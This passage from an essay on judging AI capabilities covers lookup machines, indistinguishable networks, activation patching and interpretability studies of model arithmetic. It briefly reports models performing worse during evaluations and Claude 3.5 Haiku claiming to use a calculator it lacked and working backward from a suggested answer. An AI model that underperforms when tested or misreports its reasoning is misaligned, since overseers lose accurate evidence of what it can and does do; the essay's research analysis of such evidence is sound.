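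Counting unstable answers as failures gives a very different score here from discarding them. The 13-billion-parameter model was tested on 48 pairs of items in which the character saw the move and only the verb differed. It got 43 right with "goes" and 9 right with "thinks", so it got both right in at least 4 pairs and at most 9. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also used a strict score that requires both answers to be right, which would be at most 19% for these pairs. If a tester instead discarded every pair in which the answer changed with the verb, between 4 and 14 pairs would remain, and the score would be between 64% and 100%.

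Replacing "goes" with "thinks" may not be an irrelevant change. The right answer stays the same, but the new verb is itself suggestive, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite a finding that it affects people similarly. Grzankowski and colleagues call a related difficulty the specificity problem. A tester has to decide which features of human performance belong to a capability and which merely accompany it in people. If belief-tracking required resisting every misleading verb, some people might not qualify either.

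A defender of a model could use such explanations to excuse any failure, so an explanation gives little reason to set a failure aside unless it also predicts other results. If tokens explain the trouble with "strawberry", the model should do better when spaces separate the letters. If "thinks" pushes a model towards the old place, the word should help on some items and harm on others, as it did.

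### A model that never tries

The protocol has a different problem when the tester has to discard every output. Harding and Sharadin's hypothetical model never attempts hate speech, whatever the prompt, so there are no outputs left to score. Their definition also gives a strange result if its conditional is read as in elementary logic, where "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. On that reading, a machine that always prints 57 is able to translate into Welsh, because it never tries to and the conditional is therefore true.

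They presumably mean to ask what would happen if the model did try. But this leads back to Lehrer's case of the red sweets. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) describes the man with the aversion as someone who would take a sweet if he tried, but is unable to try. Philosophers call this the Lehrer-Chisholm objection, because Roderick Chisholm raised it too.

Chisholm proposed adding the condition that nothing causally guarantees that the person won't try. Kittle answers with the case of Kasumi, who has unknowingly entered a prize draw. There is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone to say she has won a car, which she could then claim just by confirming her details. Nobody phones, so getting the car was never within her power, even though nothing guaranteed that she wouldn't confirm her details and she would have got the car if she had.

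Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, proposed the amendment that Harding and Sharadin later adopted. On their account, a person S can do φ if and only if there is some practically available action A such that, if S tried to do A, S would do φ. A need not be φ itself. Someone who freezes when she tries to dance may still be able to dance by trying to follow a partner. An action is normally practically available to people if they could reasonably decide in favour of it, given the goal. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that taking a sweet may not be available to Larry if his phobia is so strong that we can't imagine him trying.

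Kittle replies that Larry might not know about his phobia, in which case he could reasonably decide to take a sweet and still be unable to try. Kittle also thinks the amendment is circular. If trying is just acting under another description, then asking what a person can try to do is the same as asking what they can do. An account of availability that ruled out cases like Larry's would already be an account of ability, which would make the conditional unnecessary.

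The circularity is less of a problem for a language model. One can write Harding and Sharadin's measure of availability as

availability of A = Σ P(y | x, B), summed over every text y that counts as doing A,

where x is the input and B the background conditions. This formula doesn't use the word "can". For an ordinary model that refuses harmful requests, a jailbreak prompt may raise the total, so the model keeps the capability. For the perfectly trained model, the total stays close to zero under all conditions. The amended definition then implies that training removed the ability, which is the result Harding and Sharadin wanted.

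However, this makes capability depend partly on what a model tends to do. Softmax gives every token some probability, so unless a rule cuts off unlikely tokens, the total is never exactly zero, and someone has to decide how small is too small. A tester also can't check every input, so they could never be sure that a model was perfectly trained.

A little further training might also bring the behaviour back. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained model as a new one, but they accept that success after very little retraining is indirect evidence that the original already had the capability. They suggest using the amount of computation the retraining needs to measure how hard a capability is to elicit. This measure would help a developer about to publish a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can retrain the model.

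### A lower bound and no upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A model that has exploited 71% of a set of vulnerabilities can exploit at least that many. If it has exploited only 5%, better tools, different prompts or further training may still raise the figure. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have found the most a model can do. A model that fails at each part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

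The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that results depend so much on the test examples and the prompt that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system can't do a task. Similarly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the worst behaviour testers find is normally only a lower bound on the worst possible. It adds that some developers have been unable to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models. In experiments, researchers have also observed models performing worse during evaluations than in other settings, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

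Even the lower bound may be too high, because a model can pass a test from memory or by a shortcut. Barnett and Thiergart write that success on a task conclusively establishes the capability, but a success of this kind shows only that the model can produce that output. That may be all that matters if the output is a working cyberattack, though it doesn't show that the model could attack a system it has never seen.

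Failures can still be good evidence against a capability when there are enough of them and they come from different methods. Suppose again that a capable model fails a test half the time and an incapable one fails it 99% of the time. If a model fails ten such tests and the results are independent, the chance that it is capable falls from 50% to about 0.1%. If the same obstacle, such as a missing tool, affects all ten tests equally, the chance falls only to 34%, the same as after one failure. Ten prompts without the tool may therefore be weaker evidence than two prompts, one with the tool and one without. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that the limits of evaluation create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

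For some decisions, a tester doesn't need to know the most a model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that when the worry is misuse by people, evaluators would in principle only need to be better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous capabilities. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training or permission to retrain the model. But they lose these advantages if attackers get the weights, and they may not be able to match the resources of a hostile state. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or failed to draw out what models could do. They also point out that outperforming human attackers would not be enough if the danger came from a model acting on its own, because it might use capabilities that no human tester had drawn out.

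## Different capabilities with identical behaviour

Better tools, other prompts and more trials may reveal a capability that earlier tests missed, but they can't distinguish two systems that give the same outputs in every condition. Kripke's quus is a different problem because quus and addition give different answers to some sums, so a tester could use one of those sums to detect a model that computes quus.

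Two systems can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. Suppose one small network multiplies a number x by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by 3 and then by 2. Both output 6x, but the intermediate value is 2x in the first and 3x in the second. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes the general case for two-layer networks that only multiply and add. If the matrices W₁ and W₂ hold the weights of the two layers, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q, but changes the activations between the layers. In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues arranged these activations in the shape of an elephant without affecting the network's performance on its task.

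Both tiny networks can multiply by six, and it would be odd to say that only one of them can. But some philosophers think that systems with identical behaviour can differ in ways that matter much more.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that a machine could reply sensibly to whatever the judge types and still not be intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

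1. There are only finitely many sequences of sentences that people can type in an hour.
2. Some of these sequences are conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large and clever team could in principle list them all.
3. A very simple machine could store the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.
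4. For an hour, this machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types.
5. The machine is not intelligent.
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

The fifth step is the most contestable. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the thought in its replies came from the people who wrote the list. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who might seem a genius to anyone watching only one game.

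Block answers the objection that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. If programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he argues, the intelligence it showed would be its own. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun. He adds in a footnote that a machine with the same list would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by accident, because its processing would still be extremely simple. His argument therefore depends on how simple the processing is, and he admits that he can't say how rich it would have to be for the machine to count as intelligent.

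Block doesn't require intelligent beings to think as people do. If Martians behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. His argument is that at least one way of producing sensible replies doesn't count as intelligent, which leaves open whether many others do.

A program that looks up two-digit sums in a table of all 8,100 pairs is the same kind of machine. It passes both halves of the two-sided test, because changing a number leads it to a different entry and changing the wording doesn't. It is also always right, so by Harding and Sharadin's definition it can add two-digit numbers. Block can accept this, since he grants that his own machine has the capacity to reply sensibly and denies only that this capacity amounts to intelligence.

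### How big the table would have to be

The table for two-digit addition takes up only about 8 kilobytes, since no sum exceeds 198 and each fits in one byte. For ten-digit numbers, the table needs 8.1 × 10¹⁹ entries of 35 bits each, or about 350 million terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. Even if it used all of this space for sums, it could store only about one in 180 million of the answers.

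A tester can easily rule out a plain table of answers. If the tester draws a single ten-digit sum at random, a table that fits inside the model has about one chance in 180 million of containing it. Given the model's size, one correct answer without a calculator is therefore strong evidence that the model isn't just looking up complete sums.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, replies to Block in this way. He accepts that the lookup machine is logically possible, and therefore that passing a Turing test can't logically guarantee intelligence. But he proposes settling for statistical proof and very weak assumptions about what could physically exist. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so a machine that passes a long enough test can't have stored them all.

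How long is long enough? Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked this out from the physics of storage. If conversation carries β bits of information per second, about 2^(βt) different conversations are possible in t seconds. A store of radius r can hold αr³ bits, where α depends on how densely it packs them. Even if each conversation took up only one bit, the store could cover at most

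t = log₂(αr³) / β

seconds. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits per word, β is about 16.7, so each extra second multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000.

| Store | Longest conversation it can cover |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across) | 37 seconds |
| The same density, but small enough for signals to arrive in time | 27 seconds |
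| One mile in radius, at the same density | 23 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The limit depends very little on the assumptions about size. Making the radius of the universe ten times larger adds only 0.6 seconds.

Block had anticipated the objection. He estimated, on assumptions he admitted were arbitrary, that an hour-long test would require storing 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He also described a smaller machine that stores only one sensible reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the test's hundred sentences, the same assumptions give about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations, still far too many to store.

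Block's main answer is that physical size doesn't matter to his argument. He is attacking a view about what intelligence is, so a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it. If a defender adds that an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth, he takes this as a concession, because the new condition is about internal processing.

The two positions are compatible. Block is right that the definition fails, but a tester in the actual universe can still use behaviour to exclude the complete table, as Shieber argues. Shieber's point is more useful to someone testing a language model. He claims only that this argument fails to show that the Turing test is insufficient for intelligence, and he allows that another might succeed.

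His reply also doesn't rule out machines that fall between a complete table and a general method. Block imagines a hybrid that combines a smaller table with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by turning key words into stock questions. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the table must be exhaustive and not rely on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. This is a reasonable requirement for Block's argument, since each trick that saves storage also makes the processing less simple, and so makes it less obvious that the machine isn't intelligent. But hybrids are the realistic alternative that a tester needs to rule out. A language model may well have memorised many answers and use rules of thumb for the rest, and a limit on storage does not exclude that.

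Addition shows how gradual the change from memorising answers to calculating them can be. Because 23 + 34 equals 34 + 23, a table of sums can leave out nearly half of its entries. The table can be much smaller still if it holds only the 100 sums of single digits and is used with a rule for carrying, which is roughly what children learn. This method still uses a table, but we would say that a child who uses it can add. Using more of the structure of addition made the table small enough to store.

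The child's method also works for longer numbers if the child has more paper, whereas a table of complete sums would need new entries. One might therefore define the difference by what each system would do with unlimited memory. Block considers the same idea for conversation and agrees that people, unlike his machine, may have an unlimited capacity in this sense. He replies that stating the difference requires separating a system's memory from the mechanism that uses it, which again means describing the system's internals.

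### Two networks that no number of trials can separate

Storage limits don't help distinguish two systems when both are small. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed such a pair from units that can each be on or off in *The price of knowing how a network computes*.

The first system is a recurrent network, meaning its connections form loops. It has four units, and at each step each unit takes input from the other three and should turn on if an odd number of them are on. The units get this right between 78% and 85% of the time. The second system is a feed-forward chain, in which information travels in one direction. Each unit after the first copies the unit before it, and does so correctly 69.7% of the time. In both systems, the tester sets the first unit, waits two steps and reads one output unit.

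In the recurrent network, each of the other units influences the output by two routes, and the two influences cancel. What remains is the original input plus noise. If a unit is right with probability p, it preserves a share 2p − 1 of the signal, and these shares multiply. The chances that the output matches the input are therefore

recurrent network: ½(1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70) ≈ 0.578
chain: ½(1 + 0.394 × 0.394) ≈ 0.578.

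He, Wu and colleagues chose the reliability of the chain so that the numbers would agree. Each possible result has the same probability in both systems, so a million trials of this kind are no better than one for telling the systems apart.

A tester can tell the chain from the recurrent network by recording a single internal unit. After one step, the second unit of the chain usually has the same value as the input. In the recurrent network, the second unit also depends on the third and fourth, and it usually takes the opposite value to the input if exactly one of those was on at the start. The tester can expect to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, even if the sensor misreads the unit 10% of the time. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

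These figures depend on how much evidence one trial provides. To measure it, one compares how likely each result is under the two hypotheses. Suppose that one adding program is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and the tester has one of them but doesn't know which. A correct answer favours the first program by a factor of 0.9/0.8, and a wrong answer favours the second by a factor of 0.2/0.1. The factors from successive trials multiply, so their logarithms add up. If the tester has the 90% program, the average gain per trial is

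0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037.

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 82 trials on average. If both programs are right 80% of the time, the gain is zero and the total does not grow. The recording from inside the recurrent network adds about 0.17 per trial, so reaching 3.0 takes between 17 and 18 trials on average.

Comparing two known systems is the easiest case. To establish a claim such as "this network uses loops", a tester must rule out every alternative that would make it false, and He, Wu and colleagues prove that the alternative hardest to rule out determines how many trials are needed. Let D* be the average evidence per trial against that alternative when the tester divides the trials among the available experiments as well as possible, and let α be the highest chance of asserting a false claim that the tester will accept. If D* is greater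 than zero, any procedure that is sure to establish a true claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. If D* is zero, no procedure can assert the claim with a probability above α, however many trials it uses. A tester can therefore make up for a small D* by running more trials, but needs a different kind of experiment when D* is zero.

A tester can sometimes tell two systems apart without looking inside them. The recurrent network and the chain behave identically only when the tester reads the output after two steps. After four steps, the recurrent network's rules imply that its output still matches the input 51.2% of the time, while the chain retains no information about the input and matches it 50% of the time. A tester could distinguish them by waiting longer, though reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take roughly 10,000 trials. He, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that each equivalence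 they constructed depends on a particular delay or recording. But they also prove that for any delay a tester chooses, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart that behaves identically at that delay. Fixing a test's conditions in advance can therefore hide differences that would appear under other conditions.

### Equal scores from different circuits

The pair is artificial, so He, Wu and colleagues also examined trained networks. They gave a network two inputs with different correct answers and copied the activations of a few components from one run into the other. If the output switched to the other answer, those components carried the information that determined the answer. They then looked for the smallest set of components that switched the answer in more than 90% of cases.

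In one experiment, 30 small recurrent networks were trained to track whether a sequence of six binary digits had so far contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but ten needed two of their six hidden units to switch between odd and even, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

Ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m, which differed only in their random seeds, gave a similar result. One task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a coin to", where the right answer is "Anna". The runs were between 91% and 99% accurate. The components in this case were attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Two runs needed only one head, four needed two heads, and three needed three heads. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five heads.

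The differences can also arise within one run, with little change in the score. In the run that He, Wu and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Over the same period, the share of sentences on which the best single head could switch the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition than identical behaviour, however. Two models that are both 95% accurate may fail on different sentences, which a tester could discover from their outputs. The recurrent networks come closer to identical behaviour because they get all 64 possible sequences of six binary digits right, but they might still assign different probabilities to the same answers or disagree on longer sequences.

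The number of components is also a crude description of how a network works. A network that needs three units may use the same method as one that needs two, with the information spread across more units. The results show that a perfect score doesn't determine which circuit a network uses, but they don't show that the networks have different capabilities.

### Whether the difference bears on capability

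Harding and Sharadin grant, as with Kevin and the vases, that a method that is right in every case confers the capability. But they concede that their test can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in all background conditions, and they think many philosophically interesting capabilities are probably of this kind. Their example is "genuine" understanding of meaning, as opposed to sensitivity to which words tend to occur together.

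These remarks are consistent if the names of some capabilities include a method and others don't. A complete table of sums can add, but it can't add by carrying, even though it gives the same answers as a system that carries. If "understanding" is like "adding" and doesn't include a method, a system that was right in every case because it tracked patterns of words would understand by means of those patterns. If it is like "adding by carrying", the system might not understand. We can't tell from outputs which of these we mean, because that is a question about the meaning of the word.

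Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability has the same limit, because two explanations of an output fit the model's behaviour equally well if they make the same prediction for every input. A tester can then prefer the simpler explanation or look for evidence inside the model.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, more firmly reject inferring competence from outputs. Their target is Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B further trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well in many experiments, and its makers present it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues call this reasoning the ascription fallacy. Researchers see a machine produce the same results as people and credit it with the competence that explains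 those results in people, although the mechanisms may be quite different.

Da Pelo and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The developers trained Centaur to agree with human responses, so its agreement with them is unsurprising. Many internal mechanisms can produce the same responses, including retrieval and shallow rules of thumb. They also tested other language models on one of the experiments, a task in which people make two choices in a row to obtain a reward. These models had no special training on the task and received only information about its structure, but they matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur. In some cases the difference was not statistically significant.

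This is good evidence against treating Centaur's success as a sign of humanlike processing, but weaker evidence on whether the models can do the tasks. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that an aeroplane flies by a different mechanism from a bird, so it can't be used to explain how birds fly. The aeroplane can still fly, though. Their argument bears on a capability only if its definition includes the human way of exercising it, as a theory of human cognition must. They don't think a similar structure would be enough either. Their framework, LAPITHS, assesses a system by how closely its structure resembles its natural counterpart's, how general it is and how well its performance matches.

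In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Gilestro argues that people often accept that a performance is impressive and then dismiss it as mere imitation, whatever the evidence. The examples include the eighteenth-century reception of the poet Phillis Wheatley and the long reluctance to credit crows and bees with flexible thinking. Gilestro applies Ockham's razor, the principle that one shouldn't multiply entities without need, and would posit "real understanding" only if it makes an independent empirical or explanatory difference. Otherwise, the term only preserves a verdict that the sceptic had already reached.

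To apply this, Gilestro asks sceptics what result would change their minds. The answer must be measurable, apply equally to people and animals, and come before the result is known. Sceptics who can't answer are no longer making an empirical claim. Gilestro still allows agnosticism about specific further questions, such as whether a model's words are connected to the world in the right way or whether it is conscious.

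Block's objection to the lookup machine meets these conditions. One could open the machine and check whether it searches a list. The objection also applies to people, since Block says the same of someone who recites memorised replies in Chinese without knowing the language. His broader requirement that processing be "rich" does not yet meet the conditions, because he does not say what would count as rich.

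The machine also poses some difficulty for Gilestro's definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in many environments, particularly new ones, through flexible behaviour. A table that covered every situation would seem to qualify. One could reply that no situation is new to a system that has already stored a response to it, but whether the system has done so is a fact about its internal workings. Gilestro can accept this, since the paper treats evidence about mechanisms as relevant alongside behaviour.

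Requiring a difference to be "independent" is therefore weaker than requiring it to show up in behaviour. A tester can tell the recurrent network from the chain with 17 recordings, but never from their outputs at the tested delay. A hidden difference can also have practical consequences later. Suppose one network multiplies by 2 and then by 3, and another multiplies by 6,000 and then by 0.001. Both output 6x. If rounding or retraining raises the last weight by 0.01, the first network outputs 6.02x and the second 66x. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights constrains how a network represents a task internally, but robustness to noise in the inputs does not. A tester who changes only the inputs would rate the two networks as equally good, but only one might still work after a developer compressed them to save memory.

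## What evidence from inside the model adds

Anyone who read the weights of the network that multiplies by 6,000 and then by 0.001 would immediately see that a small error could ruin it. Harding and Sharadin give a more general reason for looking inside a model. They concede that behaviour never settles which explanation of an output is best, and that the best explanation is harder to identify for models than for people. When a schoolchild answers 57 to 23 + 34, her teacher can assume that she hasn't memorised thousands of sums, has learned to carry and is probably doing what she was asked. None of these assumptions is safe for a language model. Harding and Sharadin therefore think that finding the best explanation may require intervening on a model's internal states.

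### Swapping a number inside the network

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. The most direct way to intervene on them is activation patching, which copies activations from one run to another. He, Wu and colleagues used it to compare trained networks. A tester might also use it to check whether certain activations hold the first number of a sum.

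1. The tester runs the model on 23 + 34, and it answers 57.
2. The tester runs it on 40 + 12 and saves the suspected activations.
3. The tester runs it on 23 + 34 again, puts the saved activations in place of the new ones, and lets the model finish.

If the activations hold the first number and later layers use it, the model should answer 74, which is 40 + 34. If they hold the second number, it should answer 35, and if they hold the finished sum, 52. If it still answers 57, either the model doesn't use these activations or another part of the network does the same work. As a control, the tester can copy the activations from a run on "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", which should leave the answer at 57. This test has the same structure as the two-sided test, but the tester changes an internal state instead of the prompt.

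In practice a patch often shifts the probabilities without changing the answer, so researchers measure the shift. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, patched activations from prompts such as "21 + 17 =" into prompts such as "226 – 68 =". If r is the right answer to the original prompt (158) and r′ the right answer to the other (38), the effect of a patch is

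E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ],

where P is a probability before the patch and P\* the probability after it. If a patch halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05, the effect is ½(4 + 1) = 2.5. Because the two prompts differ in both numbers and in the operation, a large effect shows that a component matters to the calculation but not what it holds. Finding that out takes a narrower swap like the one above.

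### When a state represents something

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property of the input. In one hypothetical example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. Testing this explanation requires criteria for when the model's activations represent a part of speech.

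- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to do the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can be wrong about a particular input.

Researchers usually test the first criterion with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict the property from the activations alone. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

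I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once h is known. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be smaller than H(Z | h), so a good probe guarantees a minimum of information. For example, if Z is the last digit of the first number and all ten digits are equally likely, H(Z) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A probe with an average loss of 0.5 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 2.8 bits about the digit.

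However, a powerful probe can give misleading results. If the activations hold 23 and 34 separately, a large enough probe could learn to add them and output 57, even though the model had not yet added them. Harding therefore accepts only probes that could plausibly read the activations the way the model's later layers do.

Even a suitable probe shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner point out that a model may not rely on what a probe can decode, and that finding out requires an intervention. They cite an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made it worse at subject-verb agreement. In Harding's test for use, researchers likewise remove the information about a property, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse. Isolating one property is difficult because the same activations carry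 information about many. If an intervention meant to erase a digit also erased the plus sign, the model's failure would not show that it had used the information about the digit.

Researchers can test for misrepresentation by correcting the model's internal state and checking whether the output improves. This could show whether a model that answers 56 to XXIII + XXXIV has misread a numeral or isn't adding at all. If the activations for the first number correspond to 22, and replacing them with those for 23 changes the answer to 57, misreading is a much better explanation. *Representation in large language models* omits this third criterion, but it is useful in an account of capability, which has to distinguish failed attempts from other failures.

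Harding also warns that a tester who swaps activations between runs assumes part of what the swap is meant to show. The tester must assume that the model represented the other input correctly and that the two runs agree on every other property. Those assumptions are reasonable for 23 + 34 and 40 + 12 if the model answers both correctly. They are weakest when two inputs look alike to people but the model treats them differently, and such cases are often the reason for looking inside the model.

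### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of how one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces its answers. The researchers replaced parts of the network with components trained to give the same outputs using far fewer active units, then traced which units influenced which.

Researchers found that a model adding 36 and 59 used two pathways in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 leaves only one candidate.

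When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This description was poor evidence of the method the model had used. The two may differ because a model learns to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but has to find its own way of producing the answer in one step.

The same study included harder calculations in which the model wrote out its reasoning. For the square root of 0.64, the trace showed the model computing the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. For the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the trace suggested that it was guessing. In a third case, a user suggested an answer in advance. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, describes the model as settling on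 the final number first and then finding steps that led to it. Someone reading the output would see a worked calculation in all three cases. A behavioural tester could expose the backward reasoning in the third by changing the user's suggestion, but would first have to suspect it.

The traces describe a simplified copy of the network, which may not do everything the original does. The researchers checked their accounts by switching units on or off in the model. In another part of the study, they often had to push units far beyond their normal strength to get a clear effect. They concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

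### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models with public weights: two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt contained two numbers and one of the four basic arithmetic operations. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, their main focus, they kept every number and answer between 0 and 1,000 so that each was a single token. They found that a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt. Later layers then built up the answer at that position, where a probe could read it only from about halfway through the network.

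To check that they had found the parts that mattered, they replaced the activations of everything else with averages. They measured how much of the model's performance survived as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅)),

where NL is the score of the right answer divided by the highest score for any token, c is the set of parts they kept, M is the whole model, and ∅ means that they replaced everything. F is 1 if the chosen parts do as well as the whole model and 0 if they do no better than averages. It came to 0.96 over the four operations. Within the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough.

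Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158. Other neurons with different rules do the same, and their effects add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, but the researchers had drawn up the types by inspecting the neurons' activity, so the match is weaker evidence than it may seem. They also used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the 0.96 is little evidence of where its mistakes come from.

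These results help to exclude one rival explanation, that the model looks up memorised answers in a table. Shieber's argument from storage works against a table of ten-digit sums, but only 501,501 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 upwards have a sum of at most 1,000. Their answers would fit into less than a megabyte, and a model with 8 billion parameters could easily have memorised them all, so its outputs on these sums can't exclude a table. Neurons that respond to wide ranges of sums are evidence against one, because a table would need something specific to each pair.

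### Is this adding?

If "can add" means giving the right sum throughout some range, neither study gives a reason to deny that these models can add. Estimating a sum's rough size and working out its last digit is a sound method as long as the estimate is close enough, and Harding and Sharadin accept unusual methods that always work. Behavioural tests are still needed to find out how often the models are right.

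If being able to add means adding by carrying, the trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation is evidence that the model was not doing this when it answered 36 + 59 in one step. It may still be able to carry when it writes out its working, because it can then use the intermediate digits in the text. The result therefore applies only to answers given in one step, and newer models that reason at length before answering may rarely add that way.

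Nikankin and colleagues seem to have a third meaning in mind, a general procedure that would work for new and larger numbers. Their evidence is more damaging to the claim that the model has such a procedure. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 does not help to add two twelve-digit numbers. As Kripke's quus illustrates, a model with a perfect score on sums up to 1,000 could succeed or fail on longer ones. But knowing that the score depends on such neurons gives us reason to expect failure, unless the model has another method for longer numbers.

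The contrast between heuristics and algorithms is less sharp than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. A fixed set of rules whose combined outputs always give the right sum is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though an untidy one. The method taught in school differs mainly in that it also works for longer numbers.

### Looking for the cause of a changed answer

Internal evidence might also explain why a model changes its answer when a tester rewords a question. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, wrote equivalent versions of 677 GSM8K problems. They changed the characters' names in 341 and the format of the numbers in 336, so that "$5" became "5 dollars". They tested three small and fairly old models at a temperature of zero and counted a "flip" when a model solved the original but not the new version.

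| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, new number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Flips undone by patching (of 60) | 3 | 43 | 0 |
| Flips undone by best repair | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

The flip rates, such as 63% for "5 dollars", are surprisingly high given that other studies found that many wording changes lowered scores by a few points. They also leave out problems that went from wrong to right. If the new format led a model to write "18 dollars" where the answer key has "18", a strict scoring program could mark a right answer wrong. One would want to rule this out before looking for causes inside the network.

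Han and colleagues took 60 cases per model in which altering a problem had turned a right answer wrong. They replaced the activations at the altered tokens with those from the original problem, one layer at a time. In Llama 3, this restored the right answer in 43 of the 60 cases, and they conclude that its failures pass through a narrow part of the network. In the other two models, they think the disturbance spreads through many parts at once.

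The zero for Qwen is hard to interpret. Restoring the activations at every altered token in the earliest layers nearly gives the model the original problem back, so most of its answers should recover. The replacements may have been misaligned, since "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens, which shifts every later word. Another result suggests that Qwen's answers change easily between right and wrong. Switching off the whole feed-forward part of a single layer restored the right answer in 29 of its 60 cases. With 28 layers to try, some of these recoveries may be luck, and a good control would count how many right answers the same treatment makes wrong.

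Han and colleagues also tested their diagnosis by trying to repair the models. As they expected, Llama 3's failures were the easiest to fix, but the best method fixed only 27 out of 222. With these numbers, the difference between Llama 3 and Qwen could be due to chance. The experiment also included only one model of each type, so it is weak evidence for a general link between where a failure arises and how easy it is to repair.

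The evaluation protocol discards an answer that changes with the wording, but the patching results for Llama 3 give a reason to reconsider this. If restoring a few activations recovers the right answer, the rest of the network was probably still processing the problem. The changed answer then looks more like a failed attempt than like no attempt at all, so a tester should count it as a failure.

### Several explanations for one network

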